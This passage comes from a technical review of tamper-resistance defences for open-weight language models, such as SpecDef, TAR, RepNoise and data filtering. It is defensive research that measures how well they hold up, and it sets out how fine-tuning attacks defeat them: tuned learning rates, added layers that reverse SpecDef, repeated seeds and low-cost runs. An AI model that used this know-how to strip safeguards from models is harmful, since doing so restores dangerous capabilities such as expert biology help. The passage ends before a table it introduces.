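An attacker can respond by lowering the learning rate. SpecDef relies on a practical limit to this, because computers store weights with limited precision and very small updates are lost in rounding. Rosati and colleagues say that many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶. They suggest starting with the reciprocal, α = 1,000,000, although much smaller values worked in several experiments. The lower limit depends on the model, the optimiser and how the computer stores numbers, so it has to be measured for each case.

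The paper also proves a lower bound on curvature. If part of the Hessian has the form A × B × C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices, then the largest curvature is at least

σ(A) × σ_max(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how closely the directions of the three matrices align. If σ(A) is 0.1, σ_max(B) is 10,000, σ(C) is 0.5 and both cosines are 0.2, the largest curvature is at least 20. Increasing σ_max(B) tenfold raises this lower bound to 200 if the other factors stay the same. But the bound is zero if the directions are at right angles, and the defender may then need to alter more layers or more singular values.

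Rosati and colleagues connect curvature to training time using standard results on how quickly training is guaranteed to make progress. For the best methods that use only slopes, the number of steps that guarantees a given amount of progress grows with √L, so a 10,000-fold rise in L increases it a hundredfold. No such method can improve on this rate for every loss with the same L, but one can be much faster on a particular loss, as in the two-direction example. A lower bound on curvature therefore does not set a lower bound on training time, and the evidence that SpecDef stops ordinary fine-tuning comes mainly from experiments.

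### What happened in the SpecDef experiments

Rosati and colleagues usually altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. A run ended when the model scored above 60 per cent on the harmful task or its perplexity doubled (divergence). If the model diverged, a low step count is therefore a success for the defence. The table gives the average number of steps and the average final score at the lowest learning rate tested for each attack. "Some" and "all" show how many runs diverged.

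| Model and attack | No multiplier | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, some | 13 steps, 20%, all | 10 steps, 22%, all |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some | 13 steps, 62%, some | 10 steps, 4%, all |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%, some | 10 steps, 26%, all | not reported |

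The biology results at α = 10,000 are good evidence of collapse. The final score of 20 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and every run diverged at all five learning rates. No earlier method in the comparison prevented relearning at every rate tested.

A defender who set the multiplier α too low could make the model faster to attack than an unprotected one. With α at 1,000, GPT-OSS-20B reached an average score of 67 per cent in about 16 steps, compared with 580 for the unprotected model. The harmful-answer attack on Llama took 33 steps instead of 293. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up training as long as they don't cause divergence, and say that SpecDef is meant to work only with large multipliers.

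The required multiplier also depends on the harm. At α = 10,000, relearning failed completely in Llama, but the harmful-answer attack still ended with an average score of 62 per cent after 13 steps. Only some of the attack runs diverged at that setting, whereas all of them diverged at α = 1,000,000, at every learning rate tested.

Doubled perplexity is a fairly strict test for the attacker to pass, because it corresponds to an increase of about 0.69 in the average loss, which need not make a model useless. The very low final scores at large multipliers are better evidence that SpecDef denied the attacker a harmful model. Tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion leave more doubt. After an attack meant to restore its ability to produce nudity, a detector found an average of 311 instances of nudity in the unprotected version's images and none in the SpecDef version's, but a generator that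 produced only noise would also score zero.

Three optimisers that take account of curvature did not defeat SpecDef. At one learning rate, Muon, the most successful, took 140 steps with α at 1,000, compared with 316 with no defence. But every Muon run diverged when α was 100,000. These results are useful evidence that SpecDef resists a wider family of attacks, although none of these optimisers was designed specifically to defeat it.

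SpecDef is quick to apply and keeps the model's existing abilities. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds and required no training. Even with α set to 1 billion, scores on four tests of ordinary ability changed by no more than 1 point.

But SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, because steep directions affect training on any data. It satisfies the stability condition but fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods could slow only harmful training by linking particular singular values to particular kinds of data. According to the linear theory, this might work only if harmful and harmless data depend on sufficiently different directions in the model, and similar requests with different answers could be hard to separate. Researchers would also have to show that the method works on harmful data the defender had not seen.

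### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues then ask what happens when the attacker understands the defence. They first prove that changing the model's weight matrices is the only way a defender can raise the largest curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. The proof assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the non-linear parts of the network do not greatly amplify signals or their slopes. The basic proof covers simple feed-forward networks, and the paper extends it to common architectures under further technical conditions.

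The second proof gives the cost of reversing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a defended network with n layers. An attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. The model's outputs remain the same, and its size grows roughly in proportion to k. If training works once the largest singular value is no higher than m, the attacker needs

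k ≥ ln M / ln m

Each time the defender squares the multiplier M, the attacker only has to double k. For example, if m is 100 and M is 10,000, k is 2. Squaring M to 100 million raises k only to 4, and squaring it again to 10¹⁶ raises k to 8.

An experiment with one altered layer of Llama-3.1-8B agrees well with the formula. An attacker needed k = 2 to restore training when α was 10⁵, k = 3 when it was 10⁶, and k = 4 when it was 10⁹. α^(1/k) was at most 316 in every successful case and at least 1,000 in every failed one. The restored attacks took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 30 to 80 without SpecDef.

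Reversing the defence required more weights when it covered the whole model. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2, a small chat model. The extra layers increased its size from 360 million to 876 million weights before any attack, so harmless users would also have to store and run a larger model. Restoring fast training required about four times the defended model's 876 million weights when α was 10⁵, six times at 10⁶, and ten times at 10⁷.

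This growth is faster than the formula predicts for a fixed m. If k were four at 10⁵, it should be slightly below six at 10⁷, not ten. The paper explains that moderately large singular values multiply together when they occur in many layers, which lowers the level each layer can tolerate. Squaring the multiplier may therefore more than double k for a fully defended model, but three measurements on one small model are too few to establish the pattern.

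The paper also reports memory use and training time for one restored model, which had 4.99 billion weights. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary graphics card, and the time per training step rose less than threefold, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These figures fit the sixfold case, although the text is unclear about which multiplier they belong to.

The theorem shows that an informed attacker needs at most the resources required to enlarge the model, but a defender would need a lower bound. Although Rosati and colleagues consider general attacks that need fewer resources unlikely, they acknowledge that SpecDef does not hide its changes and that an adversary might be able to reverse them directly.

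Rosati and colleagues go further and conclude that the same attack applies to any defence that works by maximising training time. For defences that do so without inflating weight matrices, they partly argue this instead of proving it. For example, they dismiss defences that trap a model in a bad region of the loss because such regions are rare and difficult to find, and because random changes to the weights can help training escape. The theorem does not strictly cover BECON either, since BECON retrains the model and does not preserve its outputs exactly, but BECON's own results are reason enough to doubt its strength against large budgets. The theorem would also apply to a method that slowed only harmful training if that method relied on inflated weight matrices.

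Even a much larger multiplier would add little to the price of an attack. Common number formats can hold values up to about 10³⁸. If a defender could somehow use a singular value that large and m were still 100, k would be 19. The 36-cent fine-tuning run described earlier would then cost about $7, and even a hundredfold increase over the original 36 cents would bring it to only $36. The extra computing is a minor expense for an attacker who knows how to reverse the defence, so SpecDef's protection in the security regime depends mostly on attackers lacking that knowledge.

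## How much delay has been measured

Researchers can measure how much a defence delays an attack by running the same attack on a defended and an undefended model and comparing the recovery times:

cost multiple = recovery time of the defended model / recovery time of the undefended model

If harmful fine-tuning takes 20 steps to push the ordinary model past the harm threshold and 60 to push the defended model past it, the cost multiple is 3. The attacker pays three times as much if the steps in both attacks are the same size.

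### What a fair test includes

A claim of weak resistance needs to state the attacker's budget (steps, examples per step and number of attempts) and cover a range of settings. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends trying learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it, with a large dataset and many epochs. An attacker can try several rates and keep the best result, so the shortest recovery time across those rates matters most.

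Running the attack on an undefended model shows whether the attack is effective. If it takes 500 steps to succeed even on an undefended model, a defended model's survival for 400 steps is no evidence that the defense works. Testers also need to measure the model's ability at the same checkpoints as its harmfulness.

A tester also shouldn't count a run censored at 500 steps as a recovery time of 500 when averaging, because that would understate the delay.

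Rosati and colleagues used a 75-step attack with 300 examples in their 2024 demonstration. By similar standards, they judged the demonstration insufficient to show either weak or strong resistance.

### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training. They applied the defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning use the bounded-perturbation template described earlier, Booster and CTRAP use a simulated attack, and SDD uses coupling.

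Each attack fine-tuned a model with LoRA on the same 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps). Zloczower and colleagues ran the attack at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, close together at first and further apart later. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 held-out harmful questions and 600 multiple-choice questions. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers to the harmful questions from 0 to 1, and the multiple-choice questions measured the model's ability.

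In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

The defences made the least difference on Llama 3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. At the prices assumed earlier, computing for each attack would cost about 36 cents.

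Results for the other models varied more. These four runs all used the highest learning rate:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | not stated | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

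The attack on Vaccine left Llama 2 more harmful and more capable than at release. CTRAP is meant to make a model self-destruct when attacked, but the attack on Zephyr lowered its ability by only about 7 points and raised its harmfulness to 0.521. Whether that attack succeeded depends on how much ability the attacker needs.

VAA damaged the attacker's model more on Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while ability dropped to about the level of guessing on a four-option test. An attacker could keep the checkpoint with the best combination of harmfulness and ability, so the final scores aren't enough to judge how useful the attack was.

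VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates, so the defended model resisted this attack for 3,375 steps. However, it did not meet the stability condition, because its ability score started at 0.425, more than a third below the undefended model's 0.664.

Harmfulness rose in every run, but that includes increases as small as 0.022. The close match between the defended and undefended versions of Llama 3.1 is stronger evidence that the protection wore off. Zloczower and colleagues did not set a harm threshold, so their results give no recovery times or cost multiples.

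The experiment also used one random seed per run, one dataset and one training objective. It covered six of the fifteen defences in the survey and left out methods such as RepNoise that try to remove harmful information. Zloczower and colleagues had used the ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, so the questions were not an independent test of those models. Training ran for at most 3,375 steps, so the experiment can't show whether VAA would have protected Zephyr beyond that point.

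### How long relearning takes

Rosati and colleagues measured recovery times directly in their study of convergence-rate control. They took published models that had gone through unlearning or another defence and trained them on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, in batches of six. The stopping rules were the same as in the SpecDef tests, with accuracy measured on 255 held-out questions and a limit of 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs at four of the five learning rates:

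| Model | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

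ELM, RMU, NPO-SAM and GradDiff are unlearning methods, and not all of them were meant to withstand further training. Zloczower and colleagues adapted their SAM-unlearning method from NPO-SAM.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, fine-tuning attacks needed 1.5 times as many steps against RepNoise as against the undefended model, 3.3 times as many against TAR and 3.5 times as many against GradDiff. At 10⁻⁶, they needed more than 5.5 times as many against all three, but the runs were too short to give exact multiples. An attacker would use the fastest learning rate for each model. At those rates, the attack took 10 steps on the undefended model and 66 on TAR, or 6.6 times as many. The multiple was 5 for GradDiff, 3 for RepNoise and 2 for ELM.

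These delays were very short in absolute terms. Sixty-six steps of six questions each cover 396 questions, less than half of the training set. If each question had 200 tokens, training on them would take about ten seconds on the chip assumed earlier and cost about half a cent.

Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps. The two results come from different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Tamirisa and colleagues trained mostly on biology texts, whereas Rosati and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark as the test. Training on such questions probably raises the score faster, partly because the model can learn the format. The undefended model also scored only 48.2 per cent before the attack, so passing 60 per cent took more than recovering erased knowledge.

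The models' different starting scores could have affected the comparison, since the undefended model had to gain only 12 points and TAR had to gain 31. But ELM started lowest, at 20.4 per cent, and took only 23 steps at 10⁻⁵, which suggests that a low starting score adds little delay by itself. The paper also calls the base model Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another, so the undefended model may not be the exact version from which every defended one was made.

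The step counts are also coarse. They are consistent with checks made every ten steps, so the undefended model's recorded recovery time of 10 steps could be anywhere from 1 to 10, and TAR's true multiple could be higher than 6.6.

Averages can also hide a censored result. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ had a standard deviation of 248, which fits two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit. An attacker who made three attempts would probably have succeeded long before step 223. Reporting each run separately would show this.

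### Why the learning rate changes the multiple

When the learning rate in the relearning runs fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the undefended model's recovery time rose less than fivefold, from 20 to 93 steps. RepNoise's rose at least seventeenfold, from 30 to more than 510. If recovery required the weights to move a fixed distance, both times would have risen about tenfold, and the ratio between them would have stayed the same.

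Part of the explanation is the learning-rate schedule. The rate climbed to its peak over the first tenth of the run, or 51 steps, so a model that recovered by step 20 had trained only at rates well below the peak. With AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. Adding up the rates therefore gives a rough limit on how far a weight can have moved. The table does this on the assumption that the rate fell steadily from its peak to zero at step 510:

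| Model | Total at success, peak rate 10⁻⁵ | Total at peak rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00004 | 0.00007 at success |
| RepNoise | 0.00009 | 0.00026 without success |
| TAR | 0.00041 | 0.00026 without success |

The undefended model's weights had to move a similar distance at both learning rates. TAR's runs at the lower rate ended before its weights could have moved as far as they did in the successful runs at the higher rate, so its censored result may show only that the runs were too short. RepNoise's weights could have moved nearly three times as far at the lower rate as they did in a successful attack, yet its accuracy reached only 46.8 per cent. Small steps therefore seem to make less progress against RepNoise, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing a higher rate.

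The multiple can also depend on the optimiser. Rosati and colleagues report that curvature-aware optimisers undid the earlier defences very easily, so a multiple measured with AdamW may not hold for another optimiser.

### When small changes overturn a result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated published attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models, mostly staying within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

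A re-evaluation of RepNoise kept the original model, data, code and scoring method, and changed only the order of the training examples. Each attack was run five times. At two learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. RepNoise's published score was within the range of the new results, so it was genuine but did not show the full risk.

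TAR had the same weakness when Qi and colleagues repeated three of its original attacks with different random seeds. Both defences' results also depended on the training software, small changes to the attack settings and the wording around the test questions. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but in the published abstract they claim only "hundreds".

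Unreliable attacks are still useful to an attacker who can repeat them:

average cost of success = cost of one run / share of runs that succeed

If one run in five succeeds and each costs 36 cents, the attacker will spend $1.80 on average to get one success. A defence that defeats most runs can therefore add less to the attacker's cost than its average harmfulness score suggests.

### Searching for the strongest attack

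Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common set of tests for comparing defences. They cite a review which found that designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred in tests by other researchers.

Hossain and colleagues' main comparison covered 21 open models and nine kinds of attack, including harmless fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal activations. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. They then selected the most harmful result that kept the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, within 10 per cent of its score before the attack. If each trial cost as much as the 36-cent run, a 40-trial search would cost an attacker about $14.

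For every model, including five with published defences, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also reduced the MMLU-Pro score before any attack from 0.45 to about 0.18. The 10 per cent limit applied to each model's own starting score, so it did not count this earlier loss.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search selected the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score, even though its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. This damaged model would have looked like the attacker's best result.

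Hossain and colleagues also showed that the results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. They tuned two defences against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Under this attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison reached at least 0.82. Booster could therefore be useful against a small amount of harmful data in an ordinary training job, but these results give no reason to expect it to protect against someone who controls the whole run.

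*TamperBench* mostly covers models with up to 8 billion weights and defences that preserve refusals. In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the smaller ones. The main results give how harmful each model became under the best attack found, but not the step at which it passed a threshold, so they can't be used to calculate how many times more fine-tuning a defence forces an attacker to do.

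Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, try to include delay by scoring the whole attack. They point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps offers more protection than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate

score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × general ability

These scores are then combined over the run. TAR came last of 11 models, with roughly half the score of an undefended Llama 3.1, because its general ability was very low.

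This method shows when a defence fails but can give misleading rankings. A model with 25 per cent accuracy on WMDP-Bio and an ability of 0.3 scores 0.225. A model with 60 per cent accuracy and an ability of 0.6 would be much more useful to an attacker, yet it scores slightly better, at 0.24. The method also gives a low score to a model that collapses during an attack, although Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence. Plotting harmfulness and ability separately avoids both problems.

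### Doubling the length of the attack

Zloczower and colleagues borrow a simple check from adversarial machine learning, which includes the study of inputs designed to fool models. An attacker typically finds such an input by making many small changes, so a model can look robust just because the researcher testing it stopped too early. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to plot an attack's success against its number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps does not raise it. They could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

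The equivalent test for harmful fine-tuning is to run an attack for, say, 1,000 steps and then for 2,000. If harmfulness is much higher after the second run, the first result depended on where the tester stopped. The defence may still provide weak resistance, which allows an attack to succeed eventually, but it has little margin beyond the tested budget.

The longer attack should be a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. In the 72-run experiment, the learning rate rose for the first 337 steps and then fell towards zero by step 3,375. A checkpoint from the middle of one of these runs therefore differs from the result of an attack half as long. If harmfulness levels off near the end of a run, the cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the defence.

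A model can also pass the check and fail later. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of RepNoise, described in the previous section, the share of harmful answers barely changed between 10 and 20 epochs but had nearly tripled by 50. Doubling the run once can expose a defence that delays an attack only slightly, but a defender who wants to support a larger claim has to keep extending the run until the model crosses the threshold or the stated budget runs out.

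Published tests use far smaller computing budgets than defenders might have in mind. Each of the 72 runs had 3,375 steps, which would use less than 0.04 per cent of an amateur's $1,000 budget.

### An honest claim

Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a precise threat model and compare this with ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

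The relearning comparison has enough detail for a similar claim about TAR. At the highest learning rate, TAR's average of 66 steps and standard deviation of 25 fit individual runs of 40, 70 and 90 steps, so the claim should use the 40-step run instead of the average. An honest statement of TAR's weak resistance would be:

Fifteen attacks trained all the TAR model's weights on WMDP-Bio questions, using AdamW, batches of six, and three runs at each of five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The model did not exceed 60 per cent accuracy at any check in the first 30 steps, whereas an undefended model exceeded it within 10 steps at the highest learning rate. The fastest attack on TAR succeeded at about step 40 without doubling the model's perplexity. The three runs at the lowest rate stopped at step 510 without success, so their recovery times are unknown.

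## Whether strong resistance is possible

No experiment can demonstrate strong resistance, because every run has to stop somewhere. There is also a simple argument that no open-weight model could have it:

1. The attacker can read and change every weight.
2. Some setting of those weights, or of a larger model built from them, is harmful.
3. With enough data and computing, the attacker will find such a setting.
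4. Recovery time is therefore finite.

To achieve strong resistance, a defender has to make one of the premises false. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to make a harmful setting of the weights harder to find, and locking the weights is meant to stop the attacker from changing them.

### Testing the premises

Attackers can change every weight of a model released in the ordinary way. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also assumes that they can change the architecture, the loss and the way the model produces its answers. Attackers have this control unless something prevents them from reading or altering the weights.

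Whether a harmful setting of a model's weights exists depends on the harm and on the size of the model. If anyone could train a harmful model with the same architecture, the released model could be given the same weights, because an attacker can overwrite every number. Immunisation changes the weights the attacker starts from, but it doesn't remove the harmful setting. A very small model such as BERT-Tiny may have no setting that gives expert help with a weapon, but an attacker can add layers to it.

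The claim that the attacker will find a harmful setting is less obvious. Plain gradient descent can get stuck forever, as it did in the toy model that started at (0, 0), but an attacker can use other methods. The crudest is to try every setting in turn. A model with 6.9 billion 16-bit weights has a finite number of settings, although that number has about 33 billion digits. If the attacker can recognise a harmful model, the search must eventually succeed. But nobody could ever carry out such a search, so a proof that recovery time is finite is of little use by itself.

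A more realistic attacker who has the data could ignore the released weights and train a model from scratch, so a defence can't raise the cost of misuse above the cost of that training.

No defence can make harmful training impossible for everyone if the weights are readable and someone could build a harmful model of that kind. The strongest claim left is that harmful training costs no less from the released weights than from scratch, which is what Henderson and colleagues aimed for with task blocking.

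This claim is hard to reconcile with the model being useful. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a harmful model from scratch, and $990,000 of that pays for general abilities such as reading, reasoning and basic science. A released model that has those abilities saves the attacker $990,000, even if the harmful training still costs the full $10,000. The claim could hold for a general-purpose model only if every successful attack also destroyed its general abilities.

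A more attainable standard is to compare the released model with an equally capable one that never learned the harmful material. Developers can try to produce such a model directly by filtering the training data, or to imitate one through unlearning.

### Training without the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In a blog post of the same name, EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where users access the model through an interface the developer monitors.

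The filter has two stages. To prepare the first, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract a list of revealing terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology that the makers of WMDP had collected. The first stage searched the training data for these terms, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier could select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

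O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models and, for comparison, an unfiltered one. All had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion weights, and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This took out 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5 per cent there.

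They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents, the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. Each attack made two passes over the documents, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA.

The ordinary WMDP-Bio test was a poor measure of what the models had learned, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Before any attack, the filtered models did no better than chance on the version with separate ratings.

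The filtered models withstood the fine-tuning attacks better than an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering provided more than ten times as much resistance as existing methods applied after training. They report how accuracy changed during the attacks but not when it crossed a fixed threshold, so their results don't give a recovery time.

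Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose might therefore weaken a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

The filtered models did not do visibly worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. They stopped training once the unfiltered model had reached 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so their models were fairly weak, and none had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. How well filtering would work in a much larger model is unknown.

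### How much fine-tuning is enough?

In the ICLR conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

Each run of the attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. By the same rule of thumb as before, training the model from scratch would take about 15,800 chip-hours and cost about $32,000. The attack used less than 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining.

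An attacker could also resume pretraining on everything the strong filter removed. If those documents are of average length, they contain about 47 billion tokens, and training on them would cost about $2,700. This would probably restore most of the missing knowledge for less than a tenth of the cost of pretraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

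O'Brien and colleagues expect data, more than computing, to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP, which its makers designed to be fairly harmless. But nobody has measured how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm a model can learn from it, and once one attacker shares a dataset, others can use it for free.

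Casper overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The unfiltered model has the same architecture and did acquire the knowledge, so some setting of the weights contains it. O'Brien and colleagues published both models, so anyone who wants the knowledge in a model of this kind can download the unfiltered one.

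### What filtering cannot stop

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt includes it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made them worse at this, so combining it with filtering defended against either fine-tuning or a supplied abstract alone. No combination withstood an attack that used both.

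How much this weakness matters depends on the kind of help the attacker needs. Someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it. A model that explains the paper, connects it with others and corrects the reader's mistakes could be much more useful, but multiple-choice questions don't measure these abilities.

Filtering also seems to work poorly for harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic and similar text, and found that after safety training these models were sometimes easier to trick through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the same models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a filter can remove them, whereas a tendency to insult people or obey harmful requests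 can arise from almost any text. If so, filtering can't protect refusals, which most of the defences in earlier sections try to preserve.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology rather than just leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and added the results to the final stage of training. This made fine-tuning attacks slightly slower at best and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false texts may have familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

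### Recovery times for the filtered model

In the relearning comparison described in the previous section, Rosati and colleagues also trained the strongly filtered model on WMDP-Bio questions. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model passed 60 per cent accuracy after 126 steps on average, compared with 66 steps for TAR and 10 for undefended Llama. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent when the runs stopped at step 510.

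This was the longest delay at the highest learning rate, but 126 steps cover only 756 questions. The computing would cost about one cent at the assumed prices.

The much longer resistance in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't contradict this result, because the two attacks used different data and different tests. The filtered model started at 40.8 per cent, less than it could have scored by always choosing the longest answer, so part of its improvement may have come from learning cues such as answer length. It was also compared with Llama, which was more capable and trained on far more text, rather than with an unfiltered version of the same model, so the ratio of 126 to 10 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

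### Why removing information doesn't guarantee delay

In their October 2026 paper on certificates, Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about a harmful task is not necessarily slow to learn it. The case for filtering rests on the intuition that it would be.

They measure information with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

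I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the model's output Z. If Y is equally likely to be −1 or +1, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 bit if Z reveals Y completely, and zero if Z is always the same number.

The counterexample is in effect the earlier toy model with b fixed at 1, so it outputs aX when the correct answer is X. If the defender releases it with a = 0, the output is always 0 and has no mutual information with the correct answer, but one gradient step of size 1 still reduces the loss to zero.

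The weight a has also never been trained on harmful data, so the released weights contain no information about the attacker's dataset. Other weights in the model can hold a useful skill that the attack doesn't affect. A certificate based only on information would have to guarantee the same minimum delay for every model with zero information about the dataset, and this model limits that guarantee to at most one step.

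The attack works quickly because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to learn to output it. A large language model may be similarly quick to attack if it has learned enough general science to pick up a dangerous topic quickly. Excluding one set of harmful documents from the training data doesn't exclude everything that would help the model understand them.

Rosati and colleagues also show that a model can keep all the information about a harmful example and still relearn the harmful answer no faster than a model that never trained on it. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is also its output, and a learning rate of 0.1. It trains once on a harmful example whose answer is −1 or +1, then on 50 harmless examples whose answer is 0. The harmless examples shrink w to about 0.0005 times the harmful answer. The sign of w still reveals that answer, so the model retains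 the full bit. Fine-tuning on the harmful example at the same learning rate then takes 19 steps to bring the loss below 0.01. A model that never trained on the harmful example also takes 19 steps, and one that trained on it after the harmless examples takes 18.

The BERT-Tiny experiment described earlier gives some support to the idea that lack of exposure to a task isn't enough for strong resistance. A pretrained version that had not trained on the target news task learned it in about 75 steps, while the unlearned version needed 252. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained version was much worse at the related task that the defender wanted to preserve, and its pretraining data may have included similar news stories.

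### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

As the toy model showed, models with identical outputs can train at different speeds, so a defence may look strong only because of how the released file represents the model. Rosati and colleagues tested this on O'Brien's strongly filtered and unfiltered models. They adjusted the filtered model's weights so it would learn faster and the unfiltered model's weights so it would learn more slowly. The change took little compute, required no data or training, and left each model's outputs the same.

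Each attack then made one pass over 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in 293 updates, with three different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy at the end, both on the questions used for training and on 100 others, and the median step at which training accuracy first reached 60 per cent:

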